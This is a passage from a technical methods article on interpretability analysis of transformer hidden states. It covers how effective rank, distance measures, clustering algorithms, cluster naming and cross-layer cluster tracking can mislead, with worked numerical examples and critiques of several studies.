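If the states of the 100 tokens above are all at right angles to each other, one singular value is 3,000 and the other 99 are 10. The sum is 3,990, so the first share is 0.752 and each of the others is 0.0025. The entropy is 1.70, and the effective rank is about 5.5. If the analyst first scales every state to length 1, all the singular values are equal and the effective rank is 100. Some authors square the singular values before computing the shares, which gives the unscaled states an effective rank of only 1.01. The result therefore depends heavily on scaling and squaring, two choices that authors can easily omit from an article.

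Published figures differ just as widely. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* reports about 1.6 for GPT-2 Small and between 5 and 55 for GPT-2 Large, using raw states and unsquared singular values. Another account of the same series of experiments reports around 250 for most trained models, including the GPT-2 family, but doesn't specify whether the states were raw or normalized.

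Normalization is the most obvious explanation for the higher figure, since it would raise the effective rank. Squaring can't be the reason, because it only lowers the rank. But most of the prompts had between 300 and 512 tokens, and with that many tokens, a long first token lowers the rank less than one might expect. If there are 450 tokens at right angles to each other, one of length 3,000 and the rest of length 10, the effective rank is 76. The first token would have to be about 9,000 times as long as the others to bring the rank down to 1.6. More likely, the other states also lie mostly along a few directions, and scaling them to length 1 wouldn't change those directions.

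Even so, the two figures could both be right for the same model, because nearly all pairs of states can point in similar directions while the effective rank is in the hundreds. For example, if every pair among 450 states of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9, the effective rank is about 306. It is this high because the formula uses unsquared singular values, which gives a lot of weight to the many small ones.

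Normalization may therefore explain the gap, but the two accounts don't establish this. They may also describe different layers, since the lower figure is where the model's collapse ends up and the higher one is typical across its depth. Settling the question would require computing the rank of both raw and normalized states, each with and without the first token, for the same prompt and layer.

The figure of 250 may also partly reflect the prompts, since effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens and all the models had the same prompts. This may help explain why models with 768 and 1,600 coordinates have such similar effective ranks, which the second account describes as strange.

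The choice of measure also affects which comparisons the experiments keep. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* uses normalized states to compare layers, for example to check whether tokens keep their nearest neighbours, but discards these comparisons wherever the rank of the raw states is below 2. If token vectors with large norms cause the low rank, this rule discards layers where the comparison would have been sound.

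### What each correction discards

Centring means subtracting the layer's average state from every state. It removes a shared direction, but cosines then depend on which other states are in the sample. If a, b and c from the beginning of this section are each given a third coordinate of 10 and then centred, the cosine of a and b, originally 1, becomes −0.98, and that of a and c becomes 0.95. The nearest neighbour of a by cosine changes from b to c because directions are now measured from the average of the three. Centring does not change Euclidean distances.

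Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so all coordinates count equally. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's states over a few hundred sentences and checked how well the cosines matched the ratings. Standardizing did best, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary too much for subtracting the mean to help. Removing the seven directions of greatest variation failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

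These results show that information about word meaning can be read from the states once the influence of the outliers is removed, but not that the model weights its coordinates equally. Standardizing gives a coordinate with only tiny random variation as much influence on the distance as any other.

The analyst should leave out the first token when computing averages and standard deviations. Suppose that, on one coordinate, 99 tokens have values around 1 or −1 and the first token has 3,000. The standard deviation of all 100 values is about 298, so standardizing shrinks the gap between 1 and −1 to less than 0.01. The token must stay in the model's input, because removing it would change the other states. Massive activations also occur on punctuation and other delimiters, so it is safer to exclude tokens by length than by position, for example by leaving out any token whose vector is more than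 ten times as long as the layer's median.

Using ranks also reduces the effect of outliers. Spearman correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within the state. The states (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) become (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), and their similarity is 0.5, compared with a cosine similarity of 0.99 for the original values. This improved the match with human ratings at every layer, though often less than standardizing did. One can also rank a token's neighbours by distance and record only which ten are nearest, but an isolated token will then have ten neighbours even if all of them are far away.

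| Correction | What it deals with | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling each state to length 1 | Growth with depth, long tokens | How far an update will turn the state |
| Centring | Shared direction | The original zero point; results depend on the sample |
| Standardizing | Shared direction, outlier dimensions | Differences in scale between coordinates |
| Leaving out very long tokens | Massive activations | Any role those tokens play |
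| Ranking coordinates | Outlier dimensions | The size of every coordinate |
| Ranking neighbours | Growth with depth | How near the neighbours are |

All of these are for comparing tokens *within* a layer. Measuring how far a token travels from one layer to the next still requires the raw vectors.

### Distances between predictions

None of these corrections takes account of what the model does with a difference between two states. An alternative is to compare the predictions that the states lead to. The analyst can decode both states with the logit lens and measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

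$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

In a model with a two-token vocabulary and no normalization, a state $(x_1, x_2)$ might give the tokens scores of $x_1$ and $-x_1$. The states (1, 0) and (1, 8) are then 8 apart, but both give the first token a probability of 0.88, so the divergence between their output distributions is 0. The states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are only 2 apart, but they give the first token probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

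This distance leaves out any information that the final readout doesn't use. In early and middle layers, that can be most of the information that matters, such as what attention will pass on to later positions. The tuned lens is meant to improve on the logit lens by using a trained map for each layer, consisting of a matrix and a constant vector. It may decode middle layers better, but the distances then depend on how the map was trained as well as on the model.

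*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) describes the final readout as dividing the space into regions, one for each vocabulary entry. A state belongs to the entry $j$ with the smallest value of $\|z - c_j\|^2 - \nu_j$, where the centre $c_j$ is half of that entry's unembedding vector. The weight $\nu_j$ is a quarter of the vector's squared length, plus a bias term if the model has one. Expanding the expression shows that each region contains the states for which its entry has the highest score. The description is useful because it shows that two states can be far apart in the same region or close together on either side of a boundary. The paper's Geometric Lens extends the regions to earlier layers without training.

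A metric from Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, takes the remaining layers into account. It measures how much a small change $\delta$ in the hidden states at some layer would alter the final prediction once the later layers have run:

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top K \delta, \qquad K = J^\top F J$$

Here $J$ contains the rates at which the final scores change with each coordinate, and $F$ converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. In the example with two tokens, at the state (0, 0), a step of 0.1 along the first coordinate gives a divergence of 0.005, while a step along the second gives 0.

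The researchers used $K$ to separate directions that affect the prediction from those that barely do, then pushed the hidden states by equal amounts along each kind. Pushes along the first kind changed the predictions by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap tended to widen with depth. Since $K$ is constructed to estimate this change, the experiment mainly confirms that the estimate works. The result is still useful for trajectory analysis because most directions had little effect on the prediction, but Euclidean distance gives them the same weight as the others.

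$K$ has two limitations as a distance between tokens. First, it describes small changes around one state, but two tokens in a text are usually far apart, and each has its own $K$. An analyst could average $K$ over many states, but would then have to show that the average describes any of them well. Second, $K$ covers only the prediction at one chosen position, so a direction with no effect there may still affect the prediction at the next position.

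### Reporting several measures

No distance measure suits every question, so the analyst should choose a main one before looking at the clusters, explain the choice, and repeat the analysis with others. A sensible set is Euclidean distance on the raw states, cosine distance, and Euclidean distance on standardized states with the very high-norm tokens removed. If the claim is about predictions, the set should also include a distance between predictions. The analyst can then compare the resulting groupings at each layer using the adjusted Rand index from the stability test.

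A few numbers per layer let readers judge the measures for themselves:

- the median length of the states, and the length of the first token
- the average cosine of random pairs
- the share of that average which comes from the largest coordinate
- the effective rank with and without the first token, and whether the states were normalized and the singular values squared

Suppose nouns separate from grammatical words at layer 3 under cosine, but the separation vanishes after standardizing. A few large coordinates probably produced it. Those coordinates may really distinguish the two kinds of word, but the claim then applies only to them, not to the hidden state as a whole. The analyst can check whether they respond to nouns or, as Timkey and van Schijndel found for several outliers, to full stops and first positions. If the separation appears *only* after standardizing, it may depend on coordinates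 so small that they hardly affect the model, which is worth testing with $K$ or by changing the states directly. A separation that appears at about the same layer under all the measures is much less likely to come from the choice of distance.

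## Grouping the tokens at each layer

Each clustering algorithm defines a group differently, and the same states can form four clusters, two or none, depending on the settings.

### Four algorithms

K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns every token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on where the centres start, so analysts usually run it several times and keep the run with the smallest sum of squared distances from tokens to centres. K-means suits round clusters of similar width. It puts every token in a cluster, even a token far from all the others.

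K-means returns k clusters even when the data have none. Suppose the states lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With k = 2, k-means cuts the line at 0.5, and the variance within groups falls from 1/12 to 1/48. An analyst could truthfully report that two clusters explain 75% of the variance, although there is no gap at 0.5 or anywhere else.

Agglomerative clustering begins with every token as its own cluster and joins two clusters at a time. Ward's rule joins the two whose union adds least to the sum of squared distances from the cluster averages. For clusters A and B with sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$ and averages $m_A$ and $m_B$, the added amount is

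$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\|m_A - m_B\|^2$$

Joining two single tokens that are 2 apart carries a penalty of 2, while joining two clusters of 50 whose averages are 2 apart carries a penalty of 100. The rule therefore joins small clusters first and tends to produce compact clusters of similar size. The analyst chooses the number of clusters at which to stop, so this method too finds clusters in a structureless cloud. Unlike k-means, it produces a tree showing the order in which clusters joined. It needs the distance between every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of memory. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) puts the requirement at about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens.

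HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones, and can leave tokens unassigned. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* uses it at every layer and describes the steps. Each token gets a core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour (this k is unrelated to the number of clusters). The algorithm then replaces the distance between each pair of tokens with the largest of that distance and the two tokens' core distances, which pushes tokens in sparse regions further away. Next it connects all the tokens with the set of links that has the smallest total length, and removes these links from longest to shortest. If removing a link leaves at least the minimum cluster size on both sides, the cluster splits in two. Tokens on a side that is too small drop out of the cluster.

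This gives a tree of nested clusters, and HDBSCAN keeps the most persistent ones. Each token in a cluster contributes 1/(distance at which the token leaves) minus 1/(distance at which the cluster appeared), and the cluster's score is the sum of these contributions. If two smaller clusters have a higher combined score than the cluster they split from, HDBSCAN keeps the smaller ones.

Density-peak clustering estimates how dense the states are around each token and treats the local maxima as candidate clusters. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, use a version that computes the density from the distance $r$ to the token's 16th nearest neighbour:

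$$\rho = \frac{16}{N V}, \qquad V \propto r^{d}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the volume of a ball of radius $r$, and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the states vary locally. The intrinsic dimension can be estimated from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the 32nd neighbour is typically 1.05 times as far away as the 16th, then $1.05^d = 2$ and $d$ is about 14. With $d = 14$, doubling $r$ lowers the density by a factor of $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. With $d = 768$, the factor would have more than 200 digits.

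Some peaks appear only by chance in the sample. To remove them, the algorithm compares each peak with the saddle, the densest point on the border with a neighbouring cluster, and merges the two clusters if the difference isn't statistically reliable. The setting Z is the number of standard errors that the difference in log density has to exceed, and Doimo and colleagues set it to 1.6. A log-density estimate from 16 neighbours has a standard error of about 1/√16, or 0.25, so if the two errors are independent, a peak has to be about 1.8 times as dense as the saddle to stay separate. Doimo and colleagues prefer this method to k-means because it doesn't require them to choose the number of clusters in advance or assume that clusters are convex. Z and the number of neighbours still affect how many clusters it finds.

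### Nine tokens and several answers

Suppose a layer represents nine tokens by one coordinate each, with the values 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24, 25 and 60. If HDBSCAN sets each token's core distance to the distance to its nearest neighbour, its adjusted distances equal the ordinary ones. It first removes the longest link, from 25 to 60, which leaves the token at 60 unassigned. It then removes the link from 5 to 20, which leaves two groups of four. Each group splits into two pairs at a distance of 3, and the pairs split into single tokens at a distance of 1.

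With a minimum size of 2, a group of four scores 4 × (1/3 − 1/15), or 1.07, and its two pairs together score 4 × (1 − 1/3), or 2.67, so HDBSCAN keeps the pairs. With a minimum size of 3, the pairs are too small to count as clusters, so HDBSCAN keeps the groups of four.

| Algorithm and setting | Clusters |
|---|---|
| K-means, k = 2 | {0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24, 25}, {60} |
| K-means, k = 3 | {0, 1, 4, 5}, {20, 21, 24, 25}, {60} |
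| K-means, k = 5 | {0, 1}, {4, 5}, {20, 21}, {24, 25}, {60} |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 2 | {0, 1}, {4, 5}, {20, 21}, {24, 25}; 60 unassigned |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 3 or 4 | {0, 1, 4, 5}, {20, 21, 24, 25}; 60 unassigned |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 5 | None; all nine unassigned |

The last row assumes HDBSCAN's usual default, which prevents it from returning the whole sample as a single cluster. With k = 2, k-means puts the token at 60 in its own cluster and groups all the others together, despite the wide gap between 5 and 20. Very long states can have the same effect in a real model.

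None of the answers is wrong. The data have structure at two scales, and the setting picks one of them.

### Choosing the settings

The silhouette score is a common way to choose k. For each token, let $a$ be its average distance to the other tokens in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A token alone in its cluster scores 0. The average score over the nine tokens is 0.64 for k = 2, 0.75 for k = 3, 0.70 for k = 4 and 0.66 for k = 5, so k = 3 is best by this measure. But the score is defined only for two or more clusters, so it can't show that the tokens form a single cluster. Cutting the evenly filled line at 0.5 gives an average of 0.63, almost the same as for the nine tokens with k = 2. Structureless data in hundreds of dimensions usually scores much lower, so no fixed value separates real clusters from arbitrary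 cuts.

The gap statistic includes the missing comparison. The analyst computes $W_k$, the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres, and does the same on artificial data without clusters:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{average of } \ln W_k \text{ on artificial data} \;-\; \ln W_k$$

The usual rule is to choose the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap for k + 1 minus one standard error. On the evenly filled line, going from one cluster to two divides $W_k$ by 4 in both the real and the artificial data, so the gap doesn't grow and the rule gives k = 1. The artificial data often fill a box evenly, which is a poor imitation of hidden states, because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. Random points with the same covariance as the states make a stricter comparison.

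Methods for choosing the number of clusters may give little help in practice. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) tried two of them on words from news articles. The best number by silhouette score was 10. They also used the elbow method to look for the point where extra clusters stop reducing the error much, but there was no such point. The error kept falling until many clusters had fewer than five words. The researchers tried values from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 by judgement, acknowledging that it may not be optimal. Their trends across layers were largely the same with 600 clusters.

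HDBSCAN's results depend heavily on the minimum cluster size. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* sets it to 2 because two tokens coming together could be an early merge, so any close pair can count as a cluster. The follow-up post, *transformers resist their own architecture*, finds about 50 clusters in every trained model, whatever its size, and suggests that this may reflect something universal. But the models were given the same prompts, and about half of the usual 300 to 512 tokens were in clusters, or roughly four or five tokens per cluster, which is close to the smallest size allowed. Repeating the count with minimum sizes of 5 and 10 would show whether the models still agree.

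It is also better to compute the adjusted Rand index only on tokens that both groupings assign to a cluster, and to report the number of those tokens separately. Suppose 225 of 450 tokens are unassigned and an analyst treats them as one more cluster. That cluster contributes 25,200 pairs to the index, while the other 225 tokens, in 50 clusters of four or five, contribute about 400 in total. The index would then mostly measure whether the two groupings leave out the same tokens.

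The clustering settings should stay the same at every layer. An analyst who tunes them layer by layer can't tell whether a change in the number of clusters comes from the model or from the settings.

### Latent concepts in BERT and similar models

Dalvi and colleagues looked for groups of tokens without specifying the categories beforehand. They started with 250,000 sentences of news, about 5 million tokens, and removed grammatical words, words that occur only once and words that occur more than ten times, which left around 210,000 tokens. They then used Ward's rule to group these into 1,000 clusters at each layer of BERT.

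Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer, together with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clusters required 174 different labels, and many were finer than a dictionary's categories. For instance, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its sibling in the tree contained those used for sums of money.

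A cluster could count as "meaningful" if its tokens shared only a suffix, a capital letter or a position in the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also saw patterns in some random sets, but so rarely that chance is unlikely to explain the 87%, although the two tasks differ. The annotators also looked at 187 clusters joined with their siblings and found that 142 of these larger groups made sense. Like the nine tokens, BERT's states form sensible groups at more than one scale, so there may be no correct number of clusters to find with a score.

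Sajjad and colleagues replaced the annotators with automatic matching, which let them cover all layers of seven models. They labelled each word with categories such as its part of speech, suffix, capitalization and meaning class. A cluster matched a category if at least 90% of the words in the cluster belonged to that category. (The article's formula divides by the number of words in the category, but its examples make sense only if you divide by the number of words in the cluster.) The share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in the multilingual model XLM-R.

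Clusters based on letter patterns were most common in the early layers, and those based on grammar in the middle and higher layers. XLM-R's vocabulary splits words into many short pieces, which gives it more letter-pattern clusters and raises its total. Merging fine parts of speech into coarse ones, such as all verb forms into "verb", also raised the totals, to 55.3% for XLNet and 81.0% for XLM-R.

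Sajjad and colleagues point out that small clusters match labels too easily. For example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective". If half of all sampled words are nouns, a random pair is all nouns one time in four, while a random group of ten is at least 90% nouns about one time in a hundred. The average cluster in these studies has over 200 tokens, so chance matches are a problem only for the smallest clusters.

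*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to CodeBERT, a model for program code, forming 350 clusters at layer 12 before and after training on three further tasks. Letter patterns are again most prominent in the lower layers. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) sorts 3.9 million tokens from 3,000 documents into 64 clusters, and the clusters into 12 groups. It can handle this many tokens because it uses k-means, which doesn't need all pairwise distances.

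### Density peaks from layer to layer

Doimo and colleagues studied how the clusters depend on the way a model learns a task. They used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and recorded the state of the last token of each prompt at every layer. Some prompts contained only the question, and others began with up to five solved examples. The researchers also fine-tuned the models, training them further on such questions.

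With five examples, Llama 3 8B had between 60 and 70 clusters in the first half of its layers, and these matched the subjects well (the adjusted Rand index reached 0.82). In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the tokens came from a single subject. Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27. After layer 16, the number of clusters fell to between 10 and 20. In the fine-tuned model, a few large clusters then contained over 70% of the questions, and more than 90% of the questions in each had the same answer letter. With five examples instead of fine-tuning, the model reached similar accuracy, but its clusters barely matched the answers (an index below 0.05). In Llama 3 70B, the two methods produced more similar clusters.

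Shared text could explain part of the match between clusters and subjects. The examples come from a set with only five per subject. If each prompt uses examples from its own subject, as is normal on this test, then all five-example prompts about chemistry contain the same five chemistry questions, and the last token can take in information from them. Two results suggest that shared text isn't the whole explanation. The index is around 0.25 in the Llama 3 models even without examples, and clusters for related subjects, such as chemistry and physics, lie close together although their examples differ. Giving every question its own examples would show how much the repetition contributes.

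Doimo and colleagues repeated the clustering with Z set to 0, which accepts every local peak, and to 4. The clusters from five-example prompts changed little, and those from prompts without examples remained mixed even at 0. The cluster counts near layer 16 are less reliable, because the intrinsic dimension peaks there at 14 to 21, and earlier work they cite found density estimates reliable only up to 15 or 20 dimensions. With five examples, the dimension falls in later layers but the number of clusters stays low, so unreliable estimates are unlikely to have caused the whole drop in clusters.

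### How clusters get their names

Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could reject a cluster as meaningless. Language models now do much of the naming, and their instructions don't always allow that. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) gives a language model the cluster's most typical tokens and the tokens that the studied model predicts after them, and asks for a label of two to six words. When the tokens are empty or only mark boundaries, the prompt adds: "Do not label it merely as an unknown concept." A model with that instruction will produce a name whether or not the cluster deserves one. (The names serve for inspection and examples, and the paper's classifiers don't receive them.)

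Under another instruction, the naming model must infer the type of content a cluster captures from the example sentences when the cluster consists mostly of the marker at the beginning of a text. But in a model that reads from left to right, the marker comes before all content, so its state is the same in every text. Any topic in the name would have to come from the sentences that happened to be in the prompt.

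*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* asks a model for names that distinguish each cluster from others in its group, and tells it to rely most on prototypical examples. Contrasting the clusters helps to avoid names like "common words", which would fit many clusters. Relying on prototypical examples makes a clear name easier to find, but the name may not fit tokens near the cluster's border, which k-means still assigns to it.

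An analyst can test a cluster's name by giving it to another person or model, along with 20 tokens from the cluster that were not used to choose the name and 20 tokens from neighbouring clusters. If the name is good, that person or model should be able to tell which tokens belong to the cluster with accuracy far above 50%. The analyst should also name random groups of tokens by the same procedure, to see how convincing a name can seem when the tokens were grouped by chance.

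### Repeated words, position and frequency

In a model without added position vectors, all occurrences of "the" have the same state at layer 0. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 2 can then count nearly every repeated word as a cluster. As attention brings in context, the occurrences move apart and some of these clusters disappear. The number of clusters may fall in the early layers for this reason alone.

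*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* separates the two cases by going from each token to its nearest neighbour, then to that token's nearest neighbour, and so on until the path forms a loop. It labels a loop "duplicate" if all its tokens are the same string and "semantic" if they are distinct. The "semantic" label is too broad, because it also applies to a loop of "Bank" and "bank", or of two unrelated words that both follow a comma. One prompt is a long row of full stops, a useful control because differences in meaning can't produce clusters in it.

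Dalvi and colleagues' limit of ten occurrences per word also helps prevent clusters of a single repeated word. A cluster of 210 tokens must contain at least 21 different words, though a cluster of ten or fewer can still consist of one. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) deliberately reintroduces the problem by adding each sentence's start marker as an extra "word", so a cluster can consist of markers alone. The markers' representations can differ because BERT reads in both directions, but you can't tell what they have in common by looking at the tokens.

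Words grouped by position can also look as if they were grouped by meaning. Dalvi and colleagues found that 35 of their 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer consisted almost entirely of words that begin a sentence. If many sentences in a sample of sports news start with a player's name, an annotator who sees only the words would call such a cluster "footballers". Capitalization causes a similar ambiguity. Sajjad and colleagues found that over 98% of the clusters that matched capitalization were groups of names of people, places and the like. To separate these explanations, the analyst needs a sample with names in the middle of sentences and other words at the start.

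It therefore helps to list, for each cluster, the number of different words, the share of the most common word, the median position and the median word frequency, next to the same figures for the whole sample. The analyst can then cluster again with only one occurrence of each word, and any cluster that disappears was probably a group of duplicates.

### Groups in a t-SNE or UMAP picture

UMAP and t-SNE plot high-dimensional states in two dimensions, keeping each token's near neighbours close where possible. The plot can't preserve every distance, because 769 points can all be equally far from one another in 768 dimensions, but only three can in a plane. With more than three such points, the plot has to place some closer together than others, and the resulting clusters may not exist in the full space. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are also unreliable, and both can change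 with the random starting point or the number of neighbours the method is set to preserve.

Some studies use the low-dimensional projection itself as data. Stanevicius, in *Mapping Reasoning Paths of Large Language Models*, projects states of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo with UMAP, links near neighbours, and concludes from the resulting graphs that poorly documented countries become generic hubs. This may be true, but UMAP could have produced the hubs by reducing 1,600 coordinates to a few. Building the same graph from the full vectors would show whether it did. Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, apply t-SNE before k-means when it improves the clustering. They score the clusters against known task labels, which t-SNE never receives, so a high score means that the states contain information about the task. The score doesn't measure how far apart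 the tasks are in the full space.

*transformers resist their own architecture* takes the safer approach of running HDBSCAN on the full states first, then using the picture only to display the labels as colours. An analyst who notices islands in the picture first can cluster the full vectors with a density-based method and compute the adjusted Rand index between those clusters and the islands. Plotting random points that have the same covariance as the states, with the same settings, shows how many islands the plotting method produces from data without clusters. Even when the clusters are real, their colours don't match across layers, because the algorithm renumbers the clusters at each layer. A red cluster at layer 5 may therefore share no tokens with a red one at layer 6.

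## Linking clusters across layers and counting merges and splits

Cluster numbers and colours don't carry over from one layer to the next, so the analyst has to link clusters by their tokens. If two clusters at neighbouring layers contain mostly the same tokens, the analyst can treat them as the same group.

The number of clusters at each layer is not enough to identify merges and splits, because it stays the same if two clusters merge while a new one forms elsewhere. The counting method can also fail. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* reports that one method returned the same number at every layer of ALBERT-xlarge, a relative of BERT that applies a single layer's weights repeatedly. The number stayed the same whatever the tokens did, so looking for drops in it would have revealed no merges.

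### Matching clusters by their members

The same post follows individual clusters with a tracking program, or tracker. It compares clusters by their Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens they share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(A,P) = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|A \cup P|}$$

The tracker ignores tokens that HDBSCAN left unassigned. It computes the overlap of every cluster at one layer with every cluster at the next. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs them off so that each cluster has at most one partner and the total overlap is as large as possible. The tracker discards pairs with an overlap below 0.1 and records four kinds of event:

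- Continuation: an earlier and a later cluster form a pair.
- Birth: a later cluster has no partner.
- Death: an earlier cluster has no partner.
- Merge: an earlier cluster has no partner, but it overlaps by at least 0.1 with a later cluster that has one.

A merged cluster also fits the definition of a death, so one can't add up the two totals without checking for double counting.

Suppose layer 4 groups tokens 1 to 12 into the clusters A = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, B = {6, 7, 8, 9} and C = {10, 11, 12}, and layer 5 groups them into P = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9} and R = {10, 11, 12}.

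| | P | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0 |
| B | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 |

Pairing A with P and C with R gives a total of 1.56, while pairing B with P and C with R gives 1.44. A therefore continues as P and C as R, and B has no partner. Since B overlaps with P by 0.44, the tracker records that B merged into P. P counts as the continuation of A rather than B only because A had one more token.

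With a minimum overlap of 0.5, the tracker would record the same event as the death of B. With a minimum of 0.6, it would also record the death of A and the birth of P.

Even a minimum overlap of 0.1 misses some merges. When a cluster joins another without losing any tokens, its overlap with the result is its own size divided by the size of the merged cluster. A pair that joins 20 other tokens has an overlap of 2/22, or 0.09, so the tracker records a death instead of a merge.

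The same minimum is too lenient for small clusters, and the clusters in these experiments have only about four or five tokens on average. Two clusters of five tokens that share one token have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, and count as a continuation. Suppose half of 450 tokens are in clusters of this size at each layer, and an analyst randomly shuffles the cluster labels among all the tokens. A cluster of five will still have, on average, 2.5 tokens that belong to some cluster at the next layer, and it will have none only one time in 32. The tracker would link most clusters by chance and record most of the rest as merges. An analyst should therefore run the tracker on shuffled labels before interpreting its continuations.

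### Recording splits

The tracker has no event for a split. If cluster A becomes {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.4. A continues as {1, 2, 3}, and {4, 5} counts as a birth, although its tokens were in A one layer earlier. A model whose clusters break up with depth could therefore appear to produce new ones. The analyst can find these splits by running the tracker from the last layer to the first, which makes them appear as merges.

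This doesn't help when the one-to-one pairing hides both a split and a merge. Let A be {1, ..., 8} and B be {9, 10, 11}. At the next layer, tokens 1 to 5 join B's tokens in P, and tokens 6 to 8 form Q. The largest overlap is between A and P, at 5/11 (0.45). But pairing A with Q and B with P gives 0.375 twice, for a higher total of 0.75, so the algorithm selects those pairs. In either direction, the tracker records only two continuations, although A has split and part of it has merged with B.

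Two separate shares describe this better than one overlap. The forward share is the part of an earlier cluster's tokens that goes to a given later cluster, and the backward share is the part of the later cluster's tokens that came from the earlier one:

$$\text{forward} = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{backward} = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|P|}$$

A merge then occurs when at least half the tokens from each of two or more earlier clusters go to the same later cluster. A split occurs when at least half the tokens in each of two or more later clusters come from the same earlier cluster. In the last example, A and B merge, because 5/8 of A's tokens and all of B's go to P. A also splits, because 5/8 of P's tokens and all of Q's come from A. The pair that joined 20 others counts as well, because its forward share is 1. For very small clusters, "at least half" can mean a single token, so it's sensible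 to also require at least two or three shared tokens.

### The figures for ALBERT

*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* tracks token clusters in ALBERT-base on a Wikipedia article of about 450 tokens. Over 48 iterations of the model's layer, the tracker found about 287 cluster trajectories, which lasted about 5 layers on average and about 27 at most. It also found roughly 57 merges, most of them early.

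ALBERT-base was trained with only 12 iterations, so three quarters of this run goes beyond what the model was trained for. *transformers resist their own architecture*, a later version of the post, attributes the eventual collapse of ALBERT's tokens to running the model for too long. The 57 merges therefore don't measure what ALBERT does when it processes a text normally. The figures for the first 12 iterations alone would be more useful.

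The post describes the slow phase of clustering as a sequence of pairwise merges, but the figures only partly support this. If each merge ended one trajectory, about 230 of the 287 trajectories ended some other way. A few may have lasted to the final iteration. The others must have dissolved into unassigned tokens, scattered, or joined clusters more than ten times their size. The last possibility is a serious problem for tracking a model that collapses. Once 400 tokens have gathered in one cluster, the tracker will record a death whenever a cluster of fewer than 40 tokens joins it, so it may miss the mergers that make up the collapse.

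The mean lifespan is hard to interpret without the shuffled control. Accidental links lengthen trajectories, but a trajectory is cut short if its cluster's tokens are unassigned for even one layer, because the gap counts as a death followed by a birth. Neither version of the post is peer reviewed, and the later one labels several explanatory passages as machine-generated, including those on HDBSCAN and the experimental setup. The tracker's rules are simple enough that an analyst who wants to reuse it should check them against its published code.

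### Following the tokens instead

A cluster path is one token's sequence of cluster labels across layers, such as 2 → 5 → 1. Comparing paths doesn't require matching clusters between layers, because two tokens have the same path if they are in the same cluster at every layer, however the algorithm numbers the clusters. Matching is necessary only for claims about the clusters themselves, for example that a token stays in the noun cluster.

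Concept Trajectory Analysis, which Smigaj introduced in 2025, describes words by such paths. Smigaj reports that 48.5% of the 1,228 words converge on shared grammatical paths. How surprising this is depends on the cluster sizes. Suppose that at each of four late layers one cluster contains 70% of the words. If the clusters at different layers were unrelated, 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the words would be in all four, and 48.5% would be about twice the chance level. But if each cluster contained 85% of the words, chance alone would give 52%. Convergence is also unavoidable if the analyst asks for few clusters at the end, because with two clusters in the last layer, at least half the words have to share one.

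In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) applied the same idea to image models and added several measures. They ran k-means at each chosen layer, stored the cluster centres, and gave each new image the label of the nearest centre. In one experiment, they trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs, with a red patch on most cat images and a blue patch on most dog images. They used 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters at four layers, which allows 24 paths.

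Of 10,000 images, 9,997 took just three of the paths. One path had 4,578 images, all but two with a blue patch. Another had 4,572, nearly all with a red patch. The 847 images on the third path had patches of mixed colours and were about half cats and half dogs. Anyone looking at examples from the first two paths would notice the patches immediately.

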